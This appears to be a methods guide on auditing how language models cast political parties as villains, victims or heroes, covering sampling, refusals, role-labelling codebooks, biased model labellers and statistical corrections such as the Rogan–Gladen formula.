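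The grid is much less precise for individual combinations of issue, party order and genre. Each combination has only 20 texts, so the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, which is far too wide to support a claim about a subset such as short stories on inflation. Jung and colleagues used a power analysis, which calculates how many runs a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, and chose 160 runs for each combination in their main experiment. Matching that number here would require 9,600 texts.

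Open prompts have no party order to swap, so adding them to the grid takes another 600 texts. A control pair with invented parties takes another 1,200.

### Chatbots, accounts and user histories

The cheapest way to collect 1,200 texts is through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts directly to a model. Most people use a chatbot website or app instead, where the company adds hidden instructions and features such as web search.

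Results can differ between the API and the chatbot interface. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. Answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and more consistent from run to run. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API requests didn't reliably close the gap. The study tested knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery, so it doesn't show how much casting would change. But because an API audit describes the model under API conditions, a claim about what ChatGPT's users read needs at least a sample from ChatGPT itself.

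Their procedure is worth copying for that sample. They opened a new chat in a clean browser for every question, switched off memory and, where possible, tools, and sent the matching requests within seconds of each other.

Real users, however, often leave memory on, which lets ChatGPT use what it has stored from earlier conversations. This may include a person's job or political views. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a field audit that tested the effect of memory. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. Participants installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the Senate candidates' policies,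 the record of the current administration, whom to vote for, and local campaign news.

Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which setting had produced it. To allow for ordinary variation between runs, the researchers measured how much two answers from the same setting differed and subtracted that amount.

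Memory still had a small effect. The gap between answers with and without memory was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between repeated answers, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. These figures are preliminary and measure slant in answers to questions, not roles in stories. But the two Harrow Court paragraphs also used emphasis to cast different villains from the same facts, so memory could plausibly affect casting too.

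An audit without user histories is more likely to miss differences between users than to get the average wrong. If memory moves the answers Democrats and Republicans get slightly toward each side's own views, the average across all users may barely change, and the audit could miss the difference between the two groups. An effect as small as the Princeton one wouldn't overturn a 30-point skew, but it might matter for a skew of 2 or 3 points. Even with memory off, the model can often see a user's full name and approximate location.

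An auditor who can't recruit real users can invent them, as *AI Pandering* (2026) did when it tested ChatGPT and Grok with AI-played users who adopted different political personas. Invented users can have histories that differ only in their politics, which isolates the effect of politics better, but real histories are messier and probably signal party less strongly. A reasonable compromise is to run the full grid without a history, then repeat one or two issues with a left-wing and a right-wing user.

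Every text also needs a record of the model, the date and whether web search was on. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, note that a model's training stops well before polling day, so anything current about a race has to come from pages it finds online. With search on, the choice of villain may therefore reflect that day's news. Models can also change, and Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the traits chatbots associated with candidates shifted over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) therefore argues for daily or weekly collection instead of one-off audits. That is expensive, but even a one-off audit can send the prompt with the parties in each order on the same day, so that the effect of a scandal or a model update isn't mistaken for a skew.

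### Refusals and rejected premises

Some replies won't contain the requested text, and discarding them can hide a skew. Suppose an auditor asks for 100 stories about a corrupt mayor from the Harbour party and 100 about one from the Hill party. The model writes all the Harbour stories and casts the mayor as the villain in 90. It refuses 40 of the Hill requests and casts the mayor as the villain in 54 of the other 60. The villain rate among completed stories is 90 per cent for both parties, but as a share of all requests it is 90 per cent for Harbour and 54 per cent for Hill. The auditor should report both rates.

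Chalkidis left refusals out of the averages, which probably mattered little because they made up only 5 per cent of replies to templates and 2 per cent of replies to AI-written prompts. IssueBench counts refusals as a separate outcome, and reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused most requests for favourable texts on 24 issues but most requests for unfavourable texts on only four. Most people would want some of that imbalance, since the issues include white supremacy and domestic violence.

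A premise rejection differs from a refusal because the model disputes the scenario instead of declining the task, for example by replying that no such border attack took place. Abboud and colleagues saw this with one version of a swapped conflict but not the other. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) found a similar imbalance when a GPT model was asked questions containing false claims about German parties. Even when the model's knowledge was strong, it challenged the claims unevenly, most often those about the far-right AfD (57 per cent), followed by those about the left-wing Die Linke (52 per cent). It also tended to reject claims about the AfD when its knowledge was weak, so better knowledge doesn't fully explain the difference. Rejecting a false claim is correct, but a model that does so more readily for one party gives that party more protection from invented accusations.

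A simple set of outcomes covers most replies:

- **Completed:** the model writes the text as asked.
- **Completed with a dispute:** it writes the text but questions the scenario.
- **Premise rejection:** it disputes the scenario and writes no text.
- **Refusal:** it declines the task.
- **Changed task:** it replaces the parties with invented ones, or asks which dispute the user means.
- **Technical failure:** the reply is empty or cut off.

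Only technical failures justify resending a prompt. If the auditor retries a refused prompt until the model writes a story, the data will look as if the model had never refused.

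## Labelling who is cast as what

A person or a model now has to read the 1,200 texts and record whom each one casts as villain, victim or hero. Either one needs a written codebook that defines each role. If the codebook is vague, labellers will fall back on their own ideas of who the villains usually are, and the audit will partly measure those ideas.

### Three roles, 22 roles or no fixed list

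The simplest codebook asks only for the three NPF roles. Otmakhova and Frermann used it for their 100 climate articles and measured how well four labellers agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers want at least 0.667. The four labellers reached 0.81 for victims, 0.76 for heroes and 0.67 for villains. They named the characters in their own words, and one of them then sorted everyone's answers into ten groups, such as politicians, activists and industry. This raised agreement because answers like "Biden" and "Democrats" counted as a match. The scores for heroes and villains were lower partly because one labeller would name a climate bill and another would name the politicians behind it.

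*Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News* (Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a much finer scheme, with 22 roles. Labellers assigned one or more of these roles to each of more than 5,800 mentions of people, organisations and places in 1,378 news articles in five languages about the Ukraine war and climate change.

| Main role | Finer roles |
|---|---|
| Protagonist | Guardian, martyr, peacemaker, rebel, underdog, virtuous |
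| Antagonist | Instigator, conspirator, tyrant, foreign adversary, traitor, spy, saboteur, corrupt, incompetent, terrorist, deceiver, bigot |
| Innocent | Forgotten, exploited, victim, scapegoat |

Labelling finer roles can reveal a skew that the three basic roles miss. If a model attributes one party's failures to incompetence and the other's to corruption, it casts both as villains equally often, but few people would say it treats them equally.

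Labellers agree with each other less often when they have so many options. Alpha was 0.56 for the whole corpus, ranging from 0.44 for Russian to 0.73 for Bulgarian, with 0.46 for English. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the labellers also had to agree on which names to mark. Some roles are also too rare to count reliably. About 84 per cent of the "innocent" labels were plain "victim", which left few examples of the other three roles in that group.

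The list also suits its two topics better than it suits others. None of the 12 antagonist roles really fits Marsh Estates, which raised the rent and went to court, though "Instigator" comes closest. Under the guidelines, labellers leave out a character if no role fits, so a housing audit that used this list could omit its main villain. Merging the 22 roles back into three causes a different problem, because martyrs and underdogs would count as heroes even though they often suffer harm.

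The guidelines also tell labellers to mark only named entities, including phrases built on a name, such as "Trump supporters". Labellers therefore skip "migrants", and they would have to skip the nurses in "Rising rents are driving nurses out of the city". The published corpus also leaves out any mention that labellers gave roles from two main categories, such as antagonist and innocent. An audit should include unnamed groups, because many political stories are about them. It should also include characters with roles from two categories, because a model may portray one party's villains as victims too more often than another's.

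Labellers can also write their own short phrase for each character instead of choosing from a list of roles, as they do in *Evaluating Taxonomy Free Character Role Labeling (TF-CRL) in News Stories* (Hobson, Ruths and Piper, 2025). In one of the paper's invented examples, a striking teacher and Mark Zuckerberg are both victims, but the teacher is labelled "Righteous Protester" and Zuckerberg "Scapegoated Visionary".

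Open-ended labels have no single right answer, so Hobson and colleagues asked crowd workers to rank labels for characters in 120 news articles. GPT-4o's labels had an average rank of 2.05, where 1 is best, and trained students' labels came last at 2.78. The workers also judged 97 per cent of GPT-4o's labels faithful to the article, against 81 per cent of the students'. This is good evidence that models can write labels people like, but weaker evidence that the labels are accurate, because a worker who shares a model's stereotype may find a stereotyped label convincing.

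Open-ended labels are most useful in a pilot, where they can reveal roles the auditor hadn't thought of. To count the labels, the auditor has to group them, which again produces a fixed list of roles.

Some researchers have extended the three NPF roles instead. Hobson and colleagues mention beneficiaries, who gain from a policy, and allies, who help heroes or victims. An auditor could add losers, who bear a policy's cost. These roles are useful for texts about budgets and taxes, which often have no villain. A model might write that one party's tax cut benefits families and the other's benefits the rich, and an auditor who counted only villains would miss the difference.

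For most audits, the best starting point is the three roles plus "none", with a follow-up question about whether each villain did harm on purpose. Short questions like these are probably easier to answer consistently than a single broad one. Otmakhova and Frermann found that two labellers agreed on an article's overall narrative 63 per cent of the time when they built it up from parts, but only 37 per cent when they chose from 16 descriptions. That comparison overstates the advantage of the first method, because its instructions supplied the hero, villain and victim in advance and two experts did the labelling.

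### Casting that no word states

Writers can cast a villain without using a word like "villain", and they can also keep one out of sight. Take three ways of reporting the attack on the border post:

- Soldiers from Country A killed four guards.
- Four guards were killed.
- Four guards died in clashes at the border.

The second sentence uses the passive voice and leaves out who did the killing. The third leaves it out too, but its verb is active, so a program that searched only for passive verbs would miss it. A better rule is to check, for each harm, whether the text names anyone as responsible. If it doesn't, the labeller records no villain and ticks a separate box for a hidden agent.

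The labeller shouldn't use general knowledge to add characters that a text only implies. Otmakhova and Frermann forbid their labellers to do this, which stops "the environment" from being labelled a victim in nearly every climate story.

Reporters often don't know who fired, so leaving out the attacker doesn't always mean they are shielding someone. In an audit, however, the prompt can state who fired. If a model then names Country A's soldiers in 95 of 100 stories where they attack, but names Country B's in only 70 of 100 stories where the roles are reversed, it treats Country B more leniently.

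Narratives also differ in how much detail they give about victims. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass, 2025) studied this in 14,280 news articles about Israel and Gaza from the year after 7 October 2023. A language model picked out each reference to civilians and sorted it by side and by whether it told an individual's story or described a group, often as a number. The study covers how human journalists portrayed victims, but not whom they cast as villains.

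| Outlet | Israeli individuals per 100 group mentions | Palestinian individuals per 100 group mentions |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 16 | 8 |
| BBC | 20 | 12 |
| CNN | 13 | 9 |
| Al Jazeera English | 7 | 9 |

All three Western outlets were more likely to present Israeli victims as individuals, but the size of the gap depends on how mentions are counted. In the BBC's raw totals, the odds of an individual portrayal were 43 per cent lower for Palestinians. AlShebli and colleagues put the figure at 15 per cent after allowing for several mentions coming from the same article. A small number of articles with many Israeli profiles probably explain much of the difference between the two figures. One long disaster story that names 20 victims could skew an audit in the same way, so the labeller should record which text each victim comes from.

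The outlets told individual Palestinians' stories less often than individual Israelis' stories, but the writing was on average no less vivid when they did. Tone would therefore have been a poor measure of this gap. The gap matters because people tend to feel more compassion for one identifiable victim than for a large group, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect.

A text can also cast doubt on whether people are victims. AlShebli and colleagues counted 951 casualty figures that BBC articles presented with wording that expressed doubt, 98 per cent of them about Palestinians. This wording included words like "reportedly" and phrases like "Hamas-run health ministry", which invites doubt but also describes who controls the ministry. Reasonable people disagree about whether that phrase unfairly discredits the figures or adds useful context, so a codebook should count it separately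 from "reportedly", as this study does.

The labeller can record whether the text presents each victim as a named individual, an unnamed individual, a group or a number, and whether it casts doubt on the harm.

### One passage, two labellers

Suppose a prompt says that the Harbour Party runs Port Ansel's council and asks for a news report on a block of unsafe flats. The model writes:

> Rosa Lind, 71, spent Tuesday night on a bench outside Port Ansel station. She is one of 340 people who lost their homes last week, when engineers declared the Quay Street flats unsafe. The building's safety inspections were cancelled in 2023 to save money. "Harbour did this," said Tom Reyes, who leads the Hill Party. His party has drawn up a plan to rehouse everyone by spring.

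Two labellers work on it separately, and a third person settles their disagreement.

| Character | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa Lind | Victim | Victim | Victim (named individual) |
| The other residents | Victim | Victim | Victim (number) |
| Engineers | None | None | None |
| Whoever cancelled the inspections | Harbour | Not named | Hidden agent |
| Harbour Party | Villain | None | None (accused in a quotation) |
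| Hill Party and its leader | Hero | Hero | Hero |

Labeller 1 has a reasonable case, because the accusation comes straight after the cancelled inspections, nobody from Harbour gets to reply, and many readers will blame the party. Labeller 2 points out that the narrator never says who cancelled the inspections.

Under the codebook, a quoted accusation counts as casting only if the narrator endorses it or gives evidence for it, and labellers can't use facts from outside the text to identify a hidden agent. According to the prompt, Harbour runs the council now, but the passage doesn't specify who ran it in 2023, so labellers give Harbour no role.

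Published codebooks treat quotations similarly. Mahmoud and colleagues tell labellers to ignore names inside quotations because a character who matters will probably appear elsewhere too. Otmakhova and Frermann count only the characters whom the narrator puts in a role. But under a strict rule, a model could put all its attacks on one party in quotations from that party's opponents, and none of them would count. The auditor can catch these attacks by reporting the characters marked "accused in a quotation" alongside the villain counts.

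The hero label also depends on a choice in the codebook. In the NPF, a promise to end the harm is enough, so Hill qualifies. Otmakhova and Frermann exclude characters whose good deeds are still in the future. Under their rule, neither Hill nor Dana Reed at Harrow Court, whose talks haven't happened yet, would be a hero. Either rule is defensible, but an auditor who switches between them halfway through could create a skew that isn't in the narratives.

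All these labels describe how a text portrays someone, fairly or not. One article in the corpus that Mahmoud and colleagues helped build complains that Western concert halls have shut out Russian musicians. The labellers recorded Russia as a victim and Carnegie Hall as a bigot, whatever they thought of the war.

### Machine labellers

Reading 1,200 texts twice, at five minutes per reading, takes 200 hours. That would cost $7,000 at the $35 an hour that Otmakhova and Frermann paid their labellers. Mahmoud and colleagues spent $5.32 on having GPT-4o label their test set, so most auditors will want a model to do at least part of the labelling.

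*Heroes, Villains, and Victims, and GPT-3* (Stammbach, Antoniak and Ash, 2022) describes an early attempt to label roles with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The researchers gave it 66 articles about fracking from a Colorado newspaper and asked questions such as "Who is the villain in the following text?" Its answers matched 63 per cent of the roles that other researchers had coded by hand, compared with 33 per cent for an older method based on word lists. GPT-3 did best on victims, at 90 per cent, but the victim was nearly always the public, so always answering "the public" would also have scored well.

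The 63 per cent accuracy covers only the 57 roles that human coders found in the 66 articles, although GPT-3 named a hero, a villain and a victim in every article. Stammbach and colleagues acknowledge that the result would have been much worse if they had scored the other answers too. Counting those 140 or so answers as errors would lower accuracy to about 18 per cent. For an article about a debate between the state's governor and a county commissioner, Elise Jones, GPT-3 named Jones as hero, victim and villain.

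The obvious remedy is to offer "none" as an answer. Gehring and Grigoletto's work on climate tweets has a version of this, since it allows any character to be neutral. Their earlier pipeline used BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, and also recorded relations between characters, such as "harm" and "protect". Relations are a useful addition to a casting audit because they show whom the villain is hurting, which a list of roles doesn't.

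Competitions have also tested role labelling. Entrants in a 2022 competition had to identify the hero, villain and victim in memes. *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on online news, for which 310 teams registered overall. Only the first of its three parts used the 22-role scheme, and in that part the organisers gave each system the names to label. The system in *FRaN-X* (2025) also has to find the characters, which is harder but closer to what an audit needs.

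*Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) prompted large language models without training them on labelled examples. *LTG at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) trained a smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, and tested which parts of an article to give it as input, since much of a long article may be irrelevant to a given character.

Mahmoud and colleagues tried both approaches on their corpus. XLM-RoBERTa chose the right main role 75 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 70 per cent. The published percentages imply that the two test sets differed in size, so the comparison is rough. Both models did much worse on the 22 finer roles, with F1 scores of 0.42 for XLM-RoBERTa and 0.38 for GPT-4o. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong labels.

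In English, GPT-4o got 83 per cent of main roles right, but only 68 per cent when each of the three roles counted equally. The higher figure can mislead because the model was clearly much worse at some roles than at others. An audit that relied on GPT-4o would have the same weakness.

Otmakhova and Frermann tested six models on a task closer to a casting audit. Each model read a whole article and chose which of ten groups was the main hero, villain or victim. The scores below are F1 averaged over the groups, so rare groups count as much as common ones.

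| Labeller | Hero | Villain | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Mixtral | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| o1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Mixtral and Llama, the two weakest models, kept choosing stereotypical characters. They named environmental activists as heroes and pollution as the villain, although either rarely had that role in the articles. Their answers seem to be based on typical climate stories. All the models except o1 gave nearly the same answers on every run, so a model can answer consistently and still make this kind of mistake.

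The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are far more capable, so the old scores are a poor guide to how many mistakes a labeller would make today. A current model may well make fewer, but the auditor still has to check whether its mistakes fall more heavily on one party.

### When the labeller shares the stereotype

An audit of casting tests whether a model tends to cast certain groups as villains. If the labeller is a model with the same bias, the measurement is partly circular. The labeller may mark a villain in an ambiguous story about the party it is biased against, but miss one in a similar story about the other party. Stammbach and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study, where GPT-3's biases may have affected the results in ways that are hard to measure.

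The bias can also hide a real skew. Suppose a model writes harsher stories about Hill, but the labeller tends to label Harbour as the villain. The labeller's mistakes will push the counts back towards an even split, and the audit will find no skew.

A swap test doesn't remove the problem, because the labeller has the same expectations of each named party in both versions. Control pairs don't reveal it either, because a labeller with strong views about two real parties may have none about two invented ones. It can therefore label the control stories perfectly and still get the real ones wrong.

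Names can change a model's judgement even when the rest of the text stays the same. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 disputed topics. The same models then gave 192,000 ratings of how far they agreed with the statements, from 0 to 100 per cent, under ten conditions. In one condition they saw no author, and in the others they read that the statement came from, for example, a person, a person from China or a particular AI model.

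Without an author's name, the models' average agreement was generally above 90 per cent. It fell for all four models when the statement supposedly came from a person from China. The drop was largest for DeepSeek's model, which is Chinese, at about 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international politics. In one case, DeepSeek's model gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 per cent when the author was "a person" and 0 per cent when it was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

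The effect varied by topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's model agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese author and slightly less with those attributed to an American one. An auditor therefore can't subtract a labeller's bias as if it had the same direction on every topic.

The words in each pair of statements were identical, so the source alone must have changed the ratings. Rating agreement with a statement is a different task from labelling roles, though, and a model might be better at identifying a villain than at ignoring who wrote a text. The labeller in a casting audit doesn't need to know which model, outlet or party a text came from, and that information is easy to leave out.

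### Checking the labeller

The most important check is to have people label a sample of the texts without seeing the labelling model's answers or knowing which model wrote each text. The sample has to include texts in which the labelling model found no villain, because otherwise nobody will discover the villains it missed. Two people should label every text in the sample, ideally people with different politics, since human labellers have expectations too.

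The auditor should then report the labeller's errors for each party. In this invented example, a model has written 100 stories about each of Port Ansel's parties and cast both as villain equally often:

| | Harbour | Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Stories that cast the party as villain | 50 | 50 |
| Villains the labeller found | 48 | 40 |
| Villains the labeller wrongly added | 8 | 2 |
| Villains in the audit's results | 56 | 42 |

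The audit reports a gap of 14 percentage points where there is none. This error is not apparent from the labeller's accuracy, which is 89 per cent overall, 90 per cent for Harbour and 88 per cent for Hill. The auditor can see it only by separating the two kinds of labelling error. The labeller missed 4 per cent of Harbour villains and 20 per cent of Hill villains, and it wrongly added a villain to 16 per cent of the other Harbour stories and 4 per cent of the other Hill stories. An auditor can use these rates to correct the counts.

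Estimating the labeller's error rates takes a fairly large sample. If people check 50 stories in which Hill is the villain and find that the labeller missed 20 per cent of them, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Checking 200 stories would halve it.

Masking the names takes much less work. The auditor replaces Harbour and Hill with "Party A" and "Party B", assigning the letters at random for each text, removes any mention of the author or outlet, and runs the labeller again. If the 14-point gap shrinks to 2 points, most of it came from the names' effect on the labeller, and the masked labels are better for the main result.

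Replacing names with letters may not hide the parties, since a text may still mention a famous policy or a leader's home town. The auditor can test this by asking the labeller to guess which party each letter stands for. If the guesses are right far more than half the time, the auditor needs to mask the other clues too. Heavy masking can make a text hard to follow, so the auditor should also check that the roles are still clear.

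The other common check is to use a second labeller from a different developer. The Princeton researchers who tested ChatGPT before the midterms did this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, although they were rating slant, not roles. Looking for disagreements between two models is an easy way to find texts that a person should read.

Agreement between models is limited evidence that a label is correct, because models from different developers can share a bias. Germani and Spitale tested four models from different companies, and all four marked down statements attributed to a person from China. Mixtral and Llama, also from different developers, over-predicted the same heroes and villains. If two models label Harbour the villain in a story where human readers see none, their agreement only makes the mistake look more credible.

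## Turning role labels into a measure of skew

Once the texts are labelled, the auditor has to work out whether a difference between two parties is larger than chance, labelling mistakes or ordinary inconsistency would produce. In an invented audit, a model writes 400 news reports about a party that has blocked a state budget. The party is Republican in 200 of the prompts and Democratic in the other 200. Nothing else differs, so this is a swap test, and an even-handed model should produce a gap close to zero. A language model then labels the reports. It labels the blockers as the villain in 120 of the reports where they are Republicans and 90 of those where they are Democrats.

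### From counts to an interval

The villain rates are 120 ÷ 200 = 0.60 and 90 ÷ 200 = 0.45, so the gap is 0.15. Another 400 texts from the same model would give a slightly different gap. A 95% confidence interval shows how different it could easily be:

gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts. The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one. It is 0.049, so the interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25. If the auditor repeated the audit many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true gap.

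Zero lies outside this interval, but that is not enough to report a skew against Republicans. The formula assumes that the 400 texts are independent of each other and that every label is right, and neither assumption is likely to be true.

### Repeated templates

The texts come from only 20 templates, with ten texts per template in each version. A template in which a party "blocks the budget hours before the deadline" will probably produce more villains than one in which it "votes down the budget", whichever party it is. The auditor therefore learns less from ten texts from one template than from ten texts from different templates.

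The intra-template correlation measures how alike such texts are. It is 0 if texts from the same template are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always get the same label. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity inflates the variance (the square of the standard error):

design effect = 1 + (texts per template − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.67, and the interval widens to between −0.01 and 0.31, which includes zero. The 200 texts for each party give about as much information as 71 independent texts. Running each template 100 times instead of ten would raise this effective sample size to just 96, whereas running 200 templates once each would raise it to 200.

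Corrections of this size occur in practice. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage tripled after allowing for the shared passages. Political text from models is also very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supportive, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. About 88 per cent of the variation was between prompts that shared a model, language and topic, and setting the temperature to zero didn't change that. Casting may well be just as sensitive, though the study measured positions rather than roles.

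The auditor can recover much of the lost precision because both parties went through the same 20 templates. A template that encourages villains raises both parties' villain rates, so subtracting one rate from the other largely cancels its effect. Suppose the "hours before the deadline" template produces nine Republican villains and seven Democratic ones out of ten each, while the "votes down" template produces four and three. The rates differ a lot between the templates, but the gaps between the parties are 0.2 and 0.1.

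The auditor therefore calculates a gap for each template and averages the 20 gaps. The average is still 0.15. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.24, the standard error is 0.24 ÷ √20 = 0.054, and the interval is 0.04 to 0.26. (With so few templates, the multiplier should be 2.09 instead of 1.96.)

Pairing helps only if the templates push both parties' rates in the same direction. If some wordings make Republicans look like wreckers and Democrats look principled, while others do the reverse, the gaps will vary widely and the interval will be wide. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing can help on a coding test with 164 problems. When two models' scores were compared separately, they had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowered this to 8 points, and also averaging several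 answers to each problem lowered it to between 2 and 4. The repeated texts in the budget audit are therefore useful, though more templates would be better.

For designs with several genres or languages, resampling is often easier than finding the right formula. The auditor draws 20 templates at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. After doing this thousands of times, the auditor takes the middle 95 per cent of the results. Abboud and colleagues resampled whole scenario templates this way when they swapped countries. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can handle paired and clustered comparisons.

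### Subtracting the control gap

The auditor still needs a baseline for the gap, so they run the same templates with two invented parties, Alder and Birch. Suppose their villain rates are 0.52 and 0.47. Subtracting this control gap of 0.05 from the original gap of 0.15 leaves 0.10. Both gaps are uncertain, so the interval for the difference between them, about −0.06 to 0.26, is wider than the interval for either gap.

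The result of the subtraction depends on an arbitrary choice of sign. Nothing makes Alder the counterpart of the Republicans, so the auditor could just as well write the control gap as −0.05 and get 0.20. Ignoring the sign doesn't entirely solve this. Even if the model treated Alder and Birch identically, chance alone would produce a control gap averaging about 0.04 in size, and the interval around the real gap already allows for chance.

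A better approach is to run several control pairs, say 19, and rank the real gap among theirs. If the model treated Republicans and Democrats like any other two names, their gap would be the largest of the 20 only one time in 20. If it were the largest, that would be good evidence that the party names matter. The 19 control pairs would take 7,600 more texts, which are easy to generate but harder to label.

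Subtraction matters much more for measures that have no sign. Abboud and colleagues score how far two answers differ and subtract the average score for control pairs, because any two long answers differ somewhat.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a simpler check, the null test. The auditor collects two batches of texts from the same model with the same prompts and compares them as if they were different. The true gap is zero, so an analysis that repeatedly shows a gap is flawed.

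### Correcting for label errors

Human checks of the labels for each party provide the two numbers needed to correct for the labeller's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real villains that the labeller finds. Specificity is the share of texts without a villain in which it correctly finds none. (In this audit, "villain" always means that the blocking party is the villain.) Together they determine the rate the labeller will report:

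measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used for imperfect medical tests since 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade text:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

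Suppose sensitivity is 0.85 and specificity is 0.90 for both parties. The corrected Republican rate is (0.60 − 0.10) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67, and the corrected Democratic rate is (0.45 − 0.10) ÷ 0.75 = 0.47. The gap grows from 0.15 to 0.20 because equal error rates had shrunk the measured difference between the parties. But the interval widens by the same factor, to between 0.05 and 0.35, so the evidence for a skew is no stronger.

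Now suppose the checks show that specificity for Republicans is only 0.65, meaning the labeller marks a Republican villain in 35 per cent of the texts where human readers see none. The corrected Republican rate is then (0.60 − 0.35) ÷ 0.50 = 0.50, and most of the gap disappears.

| Calculation | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Specificity 0.90 for both | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
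| Specificity 0.65 for Republicans, 0.90 for Democrats | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| The same errors, but averaged across the parties (0.775) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

In the last row, the auditor pools the checks to save work. The gap comes out at 0.24 when it should be 0.03, so the correction makes the estimate worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even worse case in biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another, but a correction based on shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was barely better than chance at grading the first model's answers.

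Fiedler suggests reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each side as a warning sign. In the budget audit, this is 0.50 for Republicans and 0.75 for Democrats, a difference too large to ignore.

Models that label roles could plausibly make party-specific errors. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave four models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos and varied the party name attached to them. The models were 17 percentage points more likely to label a statement negative if it carried the name of the far-right Freedom Party than if it carried no party name. The Greens' name made a positive label 14 points more likely. Human coders in an earlier experiment reacted only to those two names, but the models also reacted to the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties. The study used older models and had them label attitudes rather than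 roles.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) studied something closer to casting. They had eight models relabel economic news from Russian state television. Human coders in the original study had found that the channel linked Russian officials to good news more than to bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed that result, with the channel more likely to blame officials for bad news than to credit them for good.

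A more accurate labeller doesn't always give a better estimate. Yang and Wang also simulated three labellers measuring an effect whose true size was 1.0. One that was 85 per cent accurate and made its mistakes at random estimated the effect at 0.62. The other two were about 94 per cent accurate, but their mistakes fell mostly on one group, and their estimates were 0.37 and 1.43. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains why with algebra. If a labeller scores one group too high and the other too low by the same amount, its average error is zero, but the gap between the groups is wrong by twice that amount.

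It is also not enough for the labeller to get the overall rate right, because its errors can cancel out. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested a small model, Zephyr, on a set of tweets of which 43.0 per cent were hateful. Zephyr labelled exactly 43.0 per cent as hateful, although it missed 32 per cent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24 per cent of the others.

### How far to trust the correction

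The corrected gap of 0.03 is also an estimate, because it depends on error rates from a sample. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their interval. If people checked 50 texts with a villain and 50 without for each party, the interval for the corrected gap would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.3, which is too wide to distinguish a large skew against Republicans from a large skew against Democrats.

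With only 400 texts, the best remedy is probably to have people label all of them, which would take about 67 hours with two readers per text. A correction makes more sense for audits too large to label by hand.

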